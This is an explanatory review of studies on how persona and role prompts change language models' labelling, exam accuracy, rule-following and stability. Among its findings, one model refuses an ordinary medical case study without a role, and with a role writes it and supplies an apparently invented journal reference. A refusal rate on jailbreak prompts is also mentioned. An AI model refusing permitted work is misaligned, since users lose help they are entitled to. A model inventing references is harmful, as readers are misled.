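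A smaller experiment in the same study comes closest to a direct test on hate speech. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people had labelled tweets about Brexit. One group labelled 21% of the tweets hateful and the other 5%. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with 17 to 21% of the labels under a plain prompt, depending on the group, and with 19 to 23% when the persona named the annotator's group. Naming the group did not help, despite the large difference between the groups. The experiment used one model and six annotators, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

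Human labels helped far more than the persona prompt. When Mehrotra and colleagues used 200 human ratings to correct GPT-5.2's estimates on the offensiveness task, the error for people aged 50 and over was 5.2 points, compared with 28.4 for the persona prompt. On average, only 26 of the 200 ratings came from that age group.

### Clinicians and trained annotators

A role can also name the profession of the people who wrote the reference labels. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested such roles in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 had to detect gratitude in Reddit posts, and two harder concepts in personal writing by young women with a mental health diagnosis. The harder concepts were positive meaning making (describing something good that came of a bad experience) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgments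 about oneself, other people or the world). Each dataset had about 800 texts.

The researchers built 50 prompts per concept by randomly combining definitions, instructions and coding rules, and kept the best and the worst. They then tested three roles on the training texts and added the one that worked best. For the two harder concepts, the three roles were a clinical psychologist, a mental health counsellor and an expert annotator trained on a detailed coding manual. These roles fit the task well, since a psychology graduate student and a faculty member had produced the labels for negative core beliefs.

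The roles made little difference. Adding a role to the best prompt with examples raised F1 by 0.01 on average. Choosing the best of the 50 prompts instead of the worst raised it by 0.17, and adding well-chosen examples to the best prompt raised it by 0.03. Across 24 comparisons with and without a role, using both good and bad prompts, F1 rose in 11, fell in eight and stayed the same in five. The largest gain was 0.05, for GPT-5.4 with the worst prompt for negative core beliefs. The evaluation set had only 65 positive cases of that concept, so the study could easily have missed a small real effect.

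The difference probably arises because coding rules define what counts as an example of each label. Under one rule, a negative remark about "some people" is not a core belief, because the judgment must apply to people in general. On average, prompts with that rule had 0.11 higher precision and 0.13 lower recall. The prompt "You are a clinical psychologist" contains no such rule, and two psychologists could reasonably disagree about the same sentence.

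### Why survey answers move more

Personas seem to influence a model's answers about itself more than the labels it gives to outside texts. Drawing on earlier research, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) report in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* that personas have a limited effect on these labels but explain a sizeable share of the variation in the model's own survey answers.

People's traits also explain little of the variation in how they label text. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to measure how much of the variance in people's responses their traits could explain. The traits included attitudes and behaviour where the data recorded them. They explained at most 10.6% of the variance across ten annotation datasets covering toxicity, politeness, irony and similar judgments, compared with 72% for presidential vote in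 a 2012 American election survey.

Part of that gap arises because annotators judge many different texts, while every voter answers the same question. Removing the variance due to the texts makes the comparison fairer, but by the study's figures, traits still explain less than 15% of the remaining variance in each of the ten datasets. Most of the rest comes from differences between individuals. In the offensiveness data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, two annotators aged 50 to 54 rated the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" One gave it the lowest offensiveness score and the other gave it the highest.

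The difference makes sense. A survey question is about the respondent, and without a persona the model has little information about who that is. In a labelling task, the text usually determines most of the answer. If a post full of slurs makes "hate speech" 50 times as likely as "normal", a role that halves those odds leaves the label unchanged. The same shift would reverse the answer to a survey question on which the model slightly favoured one option.

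Survey personas can also come close to stating the answer. De Duro and colleagues had nine models fill in psychological questionnaires in roles that specified age, income, personality and a level of depression, anxiety or stress. If a model is told it is highly depressed and then scores high on a depression scale, it has mostly repeated its prompt. Demographic traits alone explained no meaningful part of the depression, anxiety or stress scores, though they helped explain life satisfaction. The advantage of surveys therefore depends on which traits the persona includes.

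Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, using four large surveys from Germany and the United States. For each survey, they picked the ten questions on which people's answers varied most and the ten on which they varied least. Six models answered as each respondent, using a persona made of five facts from that person's other answers. Models with personas matched the population best on the questions with varied answers, while models without personas did better on the questions where most people agreed. Facts that correlated with the target question in the survey data worked better than facts the models selected as relevant.

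### The case for demographic personas

Small but real differences between groups are still a reason not to dismiss demographic personas for labelling. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that ethnic background partly explains polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech, and that on some traits the differences grow as groups get further apart. A model that ignores these differences will misrepresent some groups more than others.

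Wang and colleagues argue that most studies look for the benefit in the wrong place. They split each annotator's judgment into three parts:

judgment = average view of the text + effect of the annotator's background + individual remainder

In experiments, information about the annotator's background improved the models' estimates of both the average view and the effect of the background. The models cannot use it to predict the rest of the variation in an annotator's labels, which is large enough to obscure these gains when a study scores one annotator at a time. Averaging over n annotators divides the variance of this remainder by n and leaves the average view and the background effect unchanged. Across nine prompted models and three datasets, adding the annotator's background and asking the model to reason about it raised F1 for individual labels only from 0.410 to 0.426. For the share of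 all annotators who found a text offensive, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128, and the correlation with the true share rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

Some of that improvement may come from variety in the answers rather than knowledge of the groups. Suppose 30% of annotators find a post offensive. A model that sees only the post will give nearly the same answer for every annotator. If that answer is "no", its estimate is 0% and its squared error is 0.09. If varied personas lead it to answer "yes" for 20% of annotators, the squared error falls to 0.01, even if none of those annotators found the post offensive. The study's results fit this explanation. Giving the model the annotator's background without asking it to reason about it rarely produced informative adjustments for the annotator's group, but still cut the error to 0.132, nearly as far as the full method did. Shuffling the backgrounds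 among the annotators would show how much of the gain depends on matching the right persona to the right person.

The same objection applies to the findings on survey questions with varied answers, since varied personas will produce varied answers. But this objection does not explain why Fröhling and colleagues got better results with traits that correlated with the question, because the other methods also gave each respondent a persona. A persona's content seems to matter when it has a real connection to the answer.

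Hu and Collier also found that persona prompting was more accurate on election survey questions when people's traits correlated more closely with their answers. A model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the human data could explain. On four annotation datasets, the gains were modest and came mainly from weaker models. GPT-4 improved on irony, but its average error rose slightly on the other three. Hu and Collier suggest running such a regression on a small human sample before running a large simulation. The regression misses interactions between traits, so a model could exceed it, but if it explains only 3% of the variation in labels, a demographic persona is unlikely to add much.

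## Why does a role help some tasks and harm others?

Roles rarely make exam answers or labels more accurate, but open-ended answers written in a role often get higher ratings. Two studies from 2026 measured both gains and losses. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Zizhao Hu, Mohammad Rostami and Jesse Thomason argue that a role's effect on a task depends on the stage of training at which the model learned the required skill. Ji and colleagues argue that a role changes how a model carries out a task, which brings benefits and drawbacks together. The two studies also seem to conflict on whether roles help a model follow a required format.

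### Twelve personas at three lengths

Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested 12 personas on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the models were reasoning models trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had another model (Qwen3-32B) rate each answer from 1 to 10. Eight of the personas were experts matched to those categories. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant.

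Each persona came in three lengths, about 5, 75 and 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The shortest mathematician persona was "You are a mathematician." The longest included a list of the mathematician's specialities and a warning about sign errors and other common mistakes.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B alone. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so even the smaller drop means about 500 more wrong answers, too many to be due to chance. On MT-Bench, ratings rose for writing, roleplay, reasoning (+0.40), information extraction (+0.65) and science (+0.60), and fell for coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). The safety monitor role raised the refusal rate on one set of 79 jailbreak prompts from 53.2%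 to 70.9%.

The MT-Bench result is much less certain than the MMLU one, because each category has only ten questions. If roles had no effect and each category were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the eight would rise 36% of the time. The results also vary a lot between models. This table compares each model without a persona and with the expert matched to each category:

| Model | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, expert | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, expert |
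|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 34.4% |

Mistral-7B's ratings fell in all eight categories, including roleplay, where one would most expect a persona to help. Llama-3.1-8B fits the proposed pattern better. Its ratings moved in the same direction as Qwen's in every category except writing, so the split between categories is probably not just noise. MMLU accuracy fell on all five models.

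### Did the models lose access to what they knew?

The fall in MMLU accuracy may come from the scoring method rather than from trouble recalling facts. Instead of letting the models write an answer, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and counted the most probable letter as the answer. This avoids having to find the answer in a long reply. But if a role makes the model likely to begin with a phrase such as "As an expert", all four letters become improbable, and the most probable of them may not be the answer the model would have reached.

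Llama's results suggest that something like this happened. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The study had no social science expert persona, so it used the long "helpful assistant" persona instead. The same persona lowered Llama's accuracy by only 6.2 points on MMLU's miscellaneous subjects. It seems unlikely that this persona would erase the model's knowledge of social science and leave most of the rest intact.

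Qwen's loss in the table also comes entirely from the two subject groups where the persona was "helpful assistant" instead of an expert. In science and humanities, where it was given an expert persona, its accuracy was the same as without one (68.3% and 63.6%).

The baseline kept each model's default system prompt, and Qwen's default already describes it as "a helpful assistant". Replacing the default with an empty prompt lowered Qwen's score by 0.4 points and Llama's by 4.4, so part of Llama's drop with a role prompt may come from removing its default instructions rather than from adding a role.

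### The explanation by training stage

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, using example conversations and judgments of which answers are better. Hu, Rostami and Thomason propose that a role amplifies behaviour learned in this second stage, such as tone, structure and refusal, but interferes with recall of facts learned in pretraining.

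They support this explanation with three observations. Longer personas produced larger gains and larger losses. Models with more training on system prompts reacted more strongly to personas: Llama lost 22 points on MMLU, while Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lost 1.4. And almost any persona improved the reasoning models' ratings for reasoning, coding and science, the main subjects of their extra training. These observations fit the explanation, but the models differ in many ways besides their training on system prompts.

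Zhou and colleagues compared seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. Persona traits already affected answers before instruction tuning, mostly in the same direction as afterwards. Later training multiplied the average size of the effect by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that internal representations of character traits emerge early in pretraining. Instruction tuning therefore often strengthens a sensitivity to roles that models already have.

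Zhou and colleagues also examined two steps of the later training separately in three of the model families. Training on example answers changed the persona effects unevenly. In OLMo-3, it strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of trait and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of task. The next step, training on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly scaled all the effects by a similar factor. If this also holds for expert roles, "instruction tuning" is too broad a category to predict which effects will grow.

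These results concern opinions and decisions, so they do not test the claim about factual recall. The same comparison on MMLU would test it. If the claim is right, an expert role should reduce accuracy only a little before instruction tuning and more afterwards. Another test would put the needed fact in the prompt. The loss should then mostly disappear if roles interfere with recall, but remain if they only disturb the choice of answer letter.

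*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested the claim that longer personas do more damage on a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model answered 4,488 science questions under several system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant" and a detailed profile of a profession matching the question. The median profile in the collection has about 2,500 words, roughly 30 times as many as the longest persona above. Accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower with the matching profile (95% interval −1.5 to +0.2). A profile of similar length from an unrelated profession scored 0.3 points higher than the matching one. On this model, a very long role description did little harm to accuracy, and matching it to the question brought no benefit.

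Long roles can still do harm by using up tokens and time. Kassis also gave the model 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools over many turns, within fixed limits on time and tokens. The profile lowered the share of problems solved from 56.7% to 46.7%. It was fed back into the model at every turn, which used up the token limit faster. With the profile, 88 of 180 attempts ran out of tokens or time, compared with 61 without it. In the first of three runs, the attempts that finished succeeded about 88% of the time under both prompts. This doesn't prove that the model reasoned equally well, because the prompt affects which attempts finish, but the limits account for much of the gap.

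### Using a role only where it helps

Hu, Rostami and Thomason also designed a method, called PRISM, to keep the gains from roles without the losses. It trains a model on its own answers in five steps:

1. For each of the 12 personas, the model writes questions that should benefit from that persona.
2. The model answers each question twice, once with the persona and once without.
3. The model compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
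4. A small network, the gate, learns from these results to predict whether a persona would help with a given question. It reads the model's internal state after the first layer of processing.
5. An adapter, a small set of extra weights equal to about 0.3% of the model's size, learns to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

The last step trains the adapter so that the model's word probabilities without the role, p′(y | x), come close to the original model's probabilities with the role, p(y | g, x). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. For each later question, the gate either switches the adapter on or leaves it off, in which case the original model answers unchanged.

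The double comparison in step 3 fixed a bias towards longer answers that showed more working, even when they were wrong. In an earlier version, the model scored each answer separately. On Mistral, it scored the mathematician's answer higher in 68 of 100 cases, although the independent judge's rating for mathematics fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona.

PRISM changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.1 points on the three models without reasoning training and raised their average MT-Bench ratings by 0.20 to 0.53. The gate protects accuracy mainly by keeping the adapter off. On Qwen, the gate turned the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, and without the gate the adapter lowered accuracy to 67.4%. On the two reasoning models, the gate left the adapter off for more than 97% of all questions. The gate is not especially accurate. It was right 68.8% of the time, while always predicting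 "no help" would be right about 53% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from roles. On Mistral, prompting with expert personas lowered the ratings in every category, yet an adapter trained on answers from those personas raised the average from 8.74 to 8.99. The selection in step 3 may explain this, since training a model on the better of two answers can help however the answers were produced. A fair control would have the model write both answers without a persona and keep the remaining steps the same.

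### Real requests with and without the role

Ji and colleagues started from real conversations in which a user gave a chatbot a role and then asked for something substantial, such as a clinical guideline or a piece of code. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. Both versions included the same one to three rules that a program can check, such as a required number of sentences or a ban on commas. A Qwen model then played the user for up to five turns. This produced about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each of the eight models tested.

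The program counted a response as compliant only if it met every rule. For other qualities, Qwen3.5-397B answered between three and seven yes-or-no questions about each response, and the share of passes became a score from 1 to 5. Expert depth covers such things as setting priorities and noticing trade-offs and unusual cases. Procedural completeness is whether a plan, table or program has all the parts it needs. The table shows the change in these two scores when the request included a role, and the share of responses that met every rule:

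| Model | Expert depth | Procedural completeness | Rules met, no role | Rules met, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.99 | +0.69 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.92 | +0.63 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.98 | +0.63 | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.96 | +0.80 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.39 | +0.51 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01 | −0.24 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
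| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.53 | +0.19 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.05 | +0.19 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing in depth and got worse at procedure. Llama's gain in depth was too small to distinguish from chance, which leaves six models with a clear gain. Across the four models outside the Qwen family, the average gains were only 0.24 in depth and 0.17 in procedure, but compliance fell by 24 points, about as much as in the Qwen models.

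Compliance ranged from 75 to 89% without a role and from 52 to 60% with one. Such similar results from very different models suggest that part of the drop comes from the prompts, perhaps from requests where the role and a rule conflict. The study had no control with a neutral phrase in place of the role.

In one example, the depth score of a model's response rose from 1.0 to 4.2 when the request included the words "as a data scientist". The user wanted a framework, with Python examples, to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without the role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With it, the model suggested a method for handling the small number of septic patients in the data and another for showing clinicians why the software had flagged a patient. It also warned that the large volumes of fluid used to treat sepsis can cause dangerous brain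 swelling after a head injury.

This example doesn't fit easily with the idea that roles disturb recall. The response in the role contained more specialist knowledge, and its most valuable part was medical, although the role was not. The model could evidently already supply these facts, and the role changed what it treated as relevant to the answer. A role can't improve a multiple-choice answer in this way, because the question fixes what the answer must contain.

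### How far to trust the gain in depth

Roles made the responses longer, and a longer response has more room for both detail and error. Ji and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of similar length within the Qwen family, where roles had lengthened responses the most. The gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46, and the gain in procedure from 0.69 to 0.23. A regression that adjusted for length left gains of 0.36 and 0.21, both statistically significant. The role caused the extra length, so the part of the gain removed by the adjustment is still a real effect of the role. But the adjustment does show that asking for a longer, more detailed answer might achieve much of the same effect.

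Responses in a role also tended to contain more unsupported details, such as statistics and named institutions, but this difference disappeared after the adjustment for length. In an extreme case, a model without a role refused to write a medical case study that called for references to images. When given the role of "Medical Researcher", the same model wrote the study and later supplied an apparently invented journal reference.

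The main judge was a Qwen model, which might favour responses from its own family. To check this, four models scored the same 200 pairs of responses, all written by Qwen3.5-397B. The gain in procedure was similar under every judge, from 0.49 to 0.63. The gain in depth was 0.35 with the original judge, 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 with GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. The original judge's gain in depth was much larger on the full set, at 0.96, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With roles, scores for correctness rose slightly under Qwen and Gemini but fell under GPT and Claude.

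Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing which response had the role. Their agreement with the judge on individual yes-or-no questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.70. Agreement among the people themselves was 0.62. Their depth scores correlated with the judge's at 0.84 to 0.89. This is good evidence that the judge applied its checklists much as people would. But the people used the same checklists, which a model had written, so the comparison doesn't test whether the checklists contain the right questions.

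*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* reports a similar trade-off between depth and clarity. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5. When the researchers used their best method to choose an expert role for each question, the depth rating rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the clarity rating fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities barely changed, from 4.390 to 4.382. The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, so some loss of clarity is unsurprising.

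The effect of a role also depended on the kind of question. The average rose slightly with a role, from 4.38 to 4.40, for requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain. It fell from 4.44 to 4.32 for requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Caution and extra detail help in medical advice but can detract from a simple explanation.

### Do roles improve format following or damage it?

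Hu, Rostami and Thomason conclude that expert roles help models follow formats, while Ji and colleagues found that roles made all eight models they tested break explicit rules more often. Much of this conflict comes from how each team measured format.

The first team inferred from higher MT-Bench ratings that a role improved format following. In one example, a user wanted a professional email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. Without a role, Qwen wrote a brief message. Given the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points, neither of which the user had asked for, and the rating rose from 7 to 9. The judge was rewarding a form that suits a professional email rather than checking whether the model obeyed a rule.

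Ji and colleagues describe a case where such conventions did harm. A user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German, and said that the response must not contain commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern and passed. When given the role of "analyst", it also introduced the pattern, explained its parts and added a note on how to use it. The note stated that the pattern contained no commas, as instructed, but the response failed because the surrounding explanation contained four.

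A judge that rewards helpful explanation could easily prefer the analyst's version. In this study, the judge had instructions to ignore violations of the formal rules, because the program checked those separately. The higher scores for depth and the lower rate of compliance come from the same conversations, so a single response can score well for depth and still break the rules. An application that passes a model's output straight to other software needs a check like the program's, since even a well-written explanation can make the output unusable.

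The effect also depends on the type of rule. Compliance fell most for rules about response content, such as required or forbidden words, length limits and a fixed closing phrase, and changed less for rules about outer structure, such as including a title or labelled sections. Ji and colleagues give no separate figures for the two groups, but the pattern would help explain the conflict. A role that encourages an orderly, professional layout may help with headings and tables but also lead to explanations that break a word limit or a ban on commas.

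Response length explains almost none of the drop in rule-following with a role, even though longer responses have more text in which to break a rule. In a pooled analysis of about 33,000 checks, the odds of meeting a rule with a role were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after adjusting for length, so the content a model adds to a response seems to matter more than the amount.

A role can also lower both kinds of score. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Another model judged their answers to ordinary instructions, and a program checked their compliance with explicit rules. At the start of a conversation, the models did worse on both measures in character than without a persona. A vampire's style does not help a model convert a decimal number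 to binary, whereas a professional role may earn higher ratings because its style suits the task.

The two studies that used a program found different results on whether larger models lose less. The loss from fictional characters shrank as model size increased but remained significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the Qwen3.5 family, the loss from the users' own roles grew slightly, from 24.5 points in the smallest model to 28.9 in the largest.

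## How stable and predictable is the effect of a role?

Most measurements of a role's effect use one wording of the role, one way of asking the questions and one model. A developer who relies on such a measurement needs to know whether the effect persists when any of these changes.

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested this on five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their 41 personas were 12 occupations, 27 demographic descriptions, "a human", and no persona at all. The models answered 5,013 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from history to mathematics and social customs, in 48 settings. Each setting combined three choices:

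- One of four persona wordings, from the bare words "a lawyer" to an instruction to adopt that identity and answer strictly in keeping with it.
- One of four question formats. The model gave only its answer or explained its reasoning first, with or without a reminder to consider its persona.
- A temperature of 0, 0.5 or 1.

### Three measures of instability

Accuracy instability is the average difference in a persona's accuracy between each pair of settings. If a persona scores 70%, 72% and 75% in three settings, the differences are 2, 3 and 5 points, and the average is about 3.3 points.

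Outcome instability measures how much the ranking of personas changes across settings. Guerra-Solano and Li calculate the standard deviation of each persona's rank, giving more weight to settings where the personas' accuracies differ widely. They then average these deviations and multiply by the typical spread in accuracy, so that changes in rank among personas with nearly equal accuracy count for little. The result has no natural unit and is useful only for comparing models.

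Question correctness instability measures whether a persona gets the same questions right each time:

instability = 1 − (questions right in every setting / questions right in at least one setting)

Suppose a persona takes a five-question test in three settings and gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right in the first, 1, 2 and 4 in the second, and 1, 3 and 4 in the third. Accuracy is 60% each time, so accuracy instability is zero. But only question 1 is right in every setting, and four questions are right at least once, so correctness instability is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. With only the first two settings, it would have been 1 − 2/4, or 50%. Adding settings can raise correctness instability but never lower it.

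| Model | Mean accuracy | Accuracy instability (points) | Outcome instability | Correctness instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 | 18.8 | 99.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 | 5.8 | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 | 14.3 | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 | 4.5 | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 52.8% |

Of the questions Qwen2.5-14B got right at least once in 48 attempts, it got 52.8% wrong at least once. This does not mean that half its answers change when someone edits the prompt. The figure falls to 47.7% with 27 of the settings and to 32.1% with 12.

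Chance alone could produce a figure of this size. In 32 of the 48 settings the temperature was above zero, which adds randomness, and the researchers ran each combination only once. If a model answered every question correctly 98% of the time, whatever the prompt, the probability that it would miss a given question at least once in 32 attempts would be 1 − 0.98^32, or 48%. Its correctness instability would then be about 48%, although neither the role nor the format had any effect.

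The best and worst personas changed in all five models between a stable setting and an unstable one, which is more worrying for anyone comparing personas. Some rankings are more stable. Luz de Araujo and Roth found "asexual person" and "person of atheism belief" among the ten most accurate of their 162 personas on TruthfulQA in all seven models they tested, though they used only one wording of the role.

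### Why question format mattered more than temperature

To compare the three choices, Guerra-Solano and Li varied one at a time. Changing the question format usually caused the most instability and changing the temperature the least. Their error rates, averaged over all personas, show a less uniform pattern. This table gives the gap between the best and worst option for each choice, in percentage points:

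| Model | Temperature | Persona wording | Question format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.2 | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Format had the largest effect on three of the five models. Having Qwen2.5-14B explain its reasoning first cut its error rate from about 27.5% to 25.1%. A format that prompts the model to reason moves many answers in the same direction. Temperature instead makes some answers right and others wrong at random, and over 5,000 questions these changes mostly cancel out.

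On Qwen2.5-1.5B, much of the effect may come from how replies were scored. The scoring program could not read 9.9% to 27.2% of replies, depending on the format, and the error rate varied less than this between formats. Guerra-Solano and Li conclude that unreadable replies do not explain their results. This is convincing for the 14B model, where only about 0.1% of replies were unreadable, but not for the 1.5B model.

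### Is a model without a role any steadier?

If a model's answers change just as much without a role, the role is not causing the instability. Guerra-Solano and Li include a no-persona condition in their data, but they group it with "a human" and never report it alone. They found little difference in instability between groups of personas, and they acknowledge that their measures do not isolate the effect of having a persona. Two of their four question formats also tell the model to consider its persona, which does not apply in the no-persona condition, so a clean comparison would use only the other two.

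In an appendix they argue that personas do add instability, because changing the persona within one setting also changes which questions the model gets right. This happened even with personas that should perform alike, such as "a man" and "a transgender woman". But rewording a single persona might change the answers as much, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

Studies that used no personas suggest that much of the instability would remain without them. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same test questions in 12 differently worded templates at temperature 0. People then checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test. Whether the model answered correctly varied with the template for 14% of the questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and for 48% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test.

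Guerra-Solano and Li's formula excludes questions that the model always answers wrong, so correctness instability on that GPQA sample would be at least 48%. In their own subset of 12 settings, it was 32% to 61% for the three larger models. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but a model can clearly be this unstable without any role.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, also tested models without personas at temperature 0. For each question, they measured the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. On the factual questions, paraphrasing the instruction had little effect (a share of 0.938), while reordering the options had by far the largest effect (0.485). However, it is unclear whether they counted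 an answer as changed when the model chose the same option under a new letter.

A role can reduce variation when a model answers questions about itself. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models filled in an ADHD questionnaire in about 350 separate conversations per condition. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.5 points for the default persona and 1.1 to 3.6 for personas with low, moderate or high ADHD. The wording still mattered, as the moderate persona averaged 15.1 points with one prompt design and 21.1 with another.

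The 52.8% therefore cannot be attributed to the role. The test with paraphrases of "helpful assistant" showed that roles do have some effect beyond their wording, but Guerra-Solano and Li's figures mostly measure how sensitive the models are to prompts in general.

### Does a text reveal its persona or its model?

The choice of model can also matter more than the choice of role. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated small social networks in which 20 to 40 agents wrote and commented on posts. Each agent ran on one of five open models and had a persona taken from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The system prompt gave the persona's name, bio and up to five of its earlier posts. The researchers rotated the personas among the models, so the same persona appeared on different models.

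They then trained a classifier to identify the source of a single post or comment from its words and short strings of letters. It identified the right model 92% of the time, against 20% by chance, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. It identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance among 43 personas, so the roles clearly affected the wording.

These accuracies aren't directly comparable, because choosing among 43 options is harder than choosing among five. Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged the texts for each pairing of model and persona and looked for the most similar other pairing. In 92% of cases, it had the same model but a different persona. A match on model was more likely by chance, however, because each pairing has up to 42 others with the same model and at most four with the same persona.

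More text makes the persona much easier to recognise. When the classifier had all of an agent's posts, it identified the persona 73% of the time and the model 80% of the time. With a representation designed to capture only style, it identified the persona 22% of the time and the model 76% of the time. The role mostly determined an agent's topics, while its style came from the model. GLM-4, for instance, often produced phrases such as "resonates deeply", whatever its role. The sample posts in the prompt probably strengthened the link between persona and topic, so a one-line role might be harder to recognise.

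Models also differed in how strongly they expressed a persona. Classifiers trained on a single model's texts identified the persona 22% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 51% of the time for Gemma 4. In networks that mixed four models, which model was used explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, while the persona explained 5.6%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether persona effects carry over between models by using the effects of 57 traits in one model to predict their effects in another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming no effect, the median score was 0.47. Measurements on one model therefore help predict effects in another, but they miss about half of what there is to predict. Predictions based on the target model's own behaviour before instruction tuning scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.79.

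### Training a model to perform well in any role

Developers can also try to make the model itself less sensitive to roles. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, start from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes solutions with correct answers more likely. They measure persona sensitivity with a stability score:

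stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

On a scale where 1 means that the persona makes no difference to accuracy, Qwen3 models scored 0.88 to 0.97 across 16 personas on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. Llama 3 models scored 0.50 to 0.93. Qwen3-32B had been trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the smaller Qwen3 models had learned from larger ones, but the Llama models had no such training. The families differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that this training makes accuracy depend less on the persona.

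Qwen3-32B may be weaker at role-playing than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When both models answered in the role of a kindergartener, a judge model rated Llama's answer more childlike in 50.2% of cases and Qwen's in 33.0%.

Playing a role faithfully can conflict with answering correctly. When Llama-3.1-8B was given the role of a kindergartener and asked for the distance between two points on a grid, it replied that its teacher had only taught it the numbers 1 to 10. This reply fits the role but counts as a wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B performed worst with the persona "dumb and lazy", so some of what is scored as instability is the model following its prompt.

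Ordinary RLVR trains the model π to maximise

J(π) = E[V(z)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here x is a problem, z is the model's solution, and V(z) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model π_ref. PerMix-RLVR draws a persona p at random from a pool of 25 for each problem and puts it in the system prompt, so the objective becomes

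J(π) = E[V(z)] − β · KL(π(· | x, p) ‖ π_ref(· | x, p))

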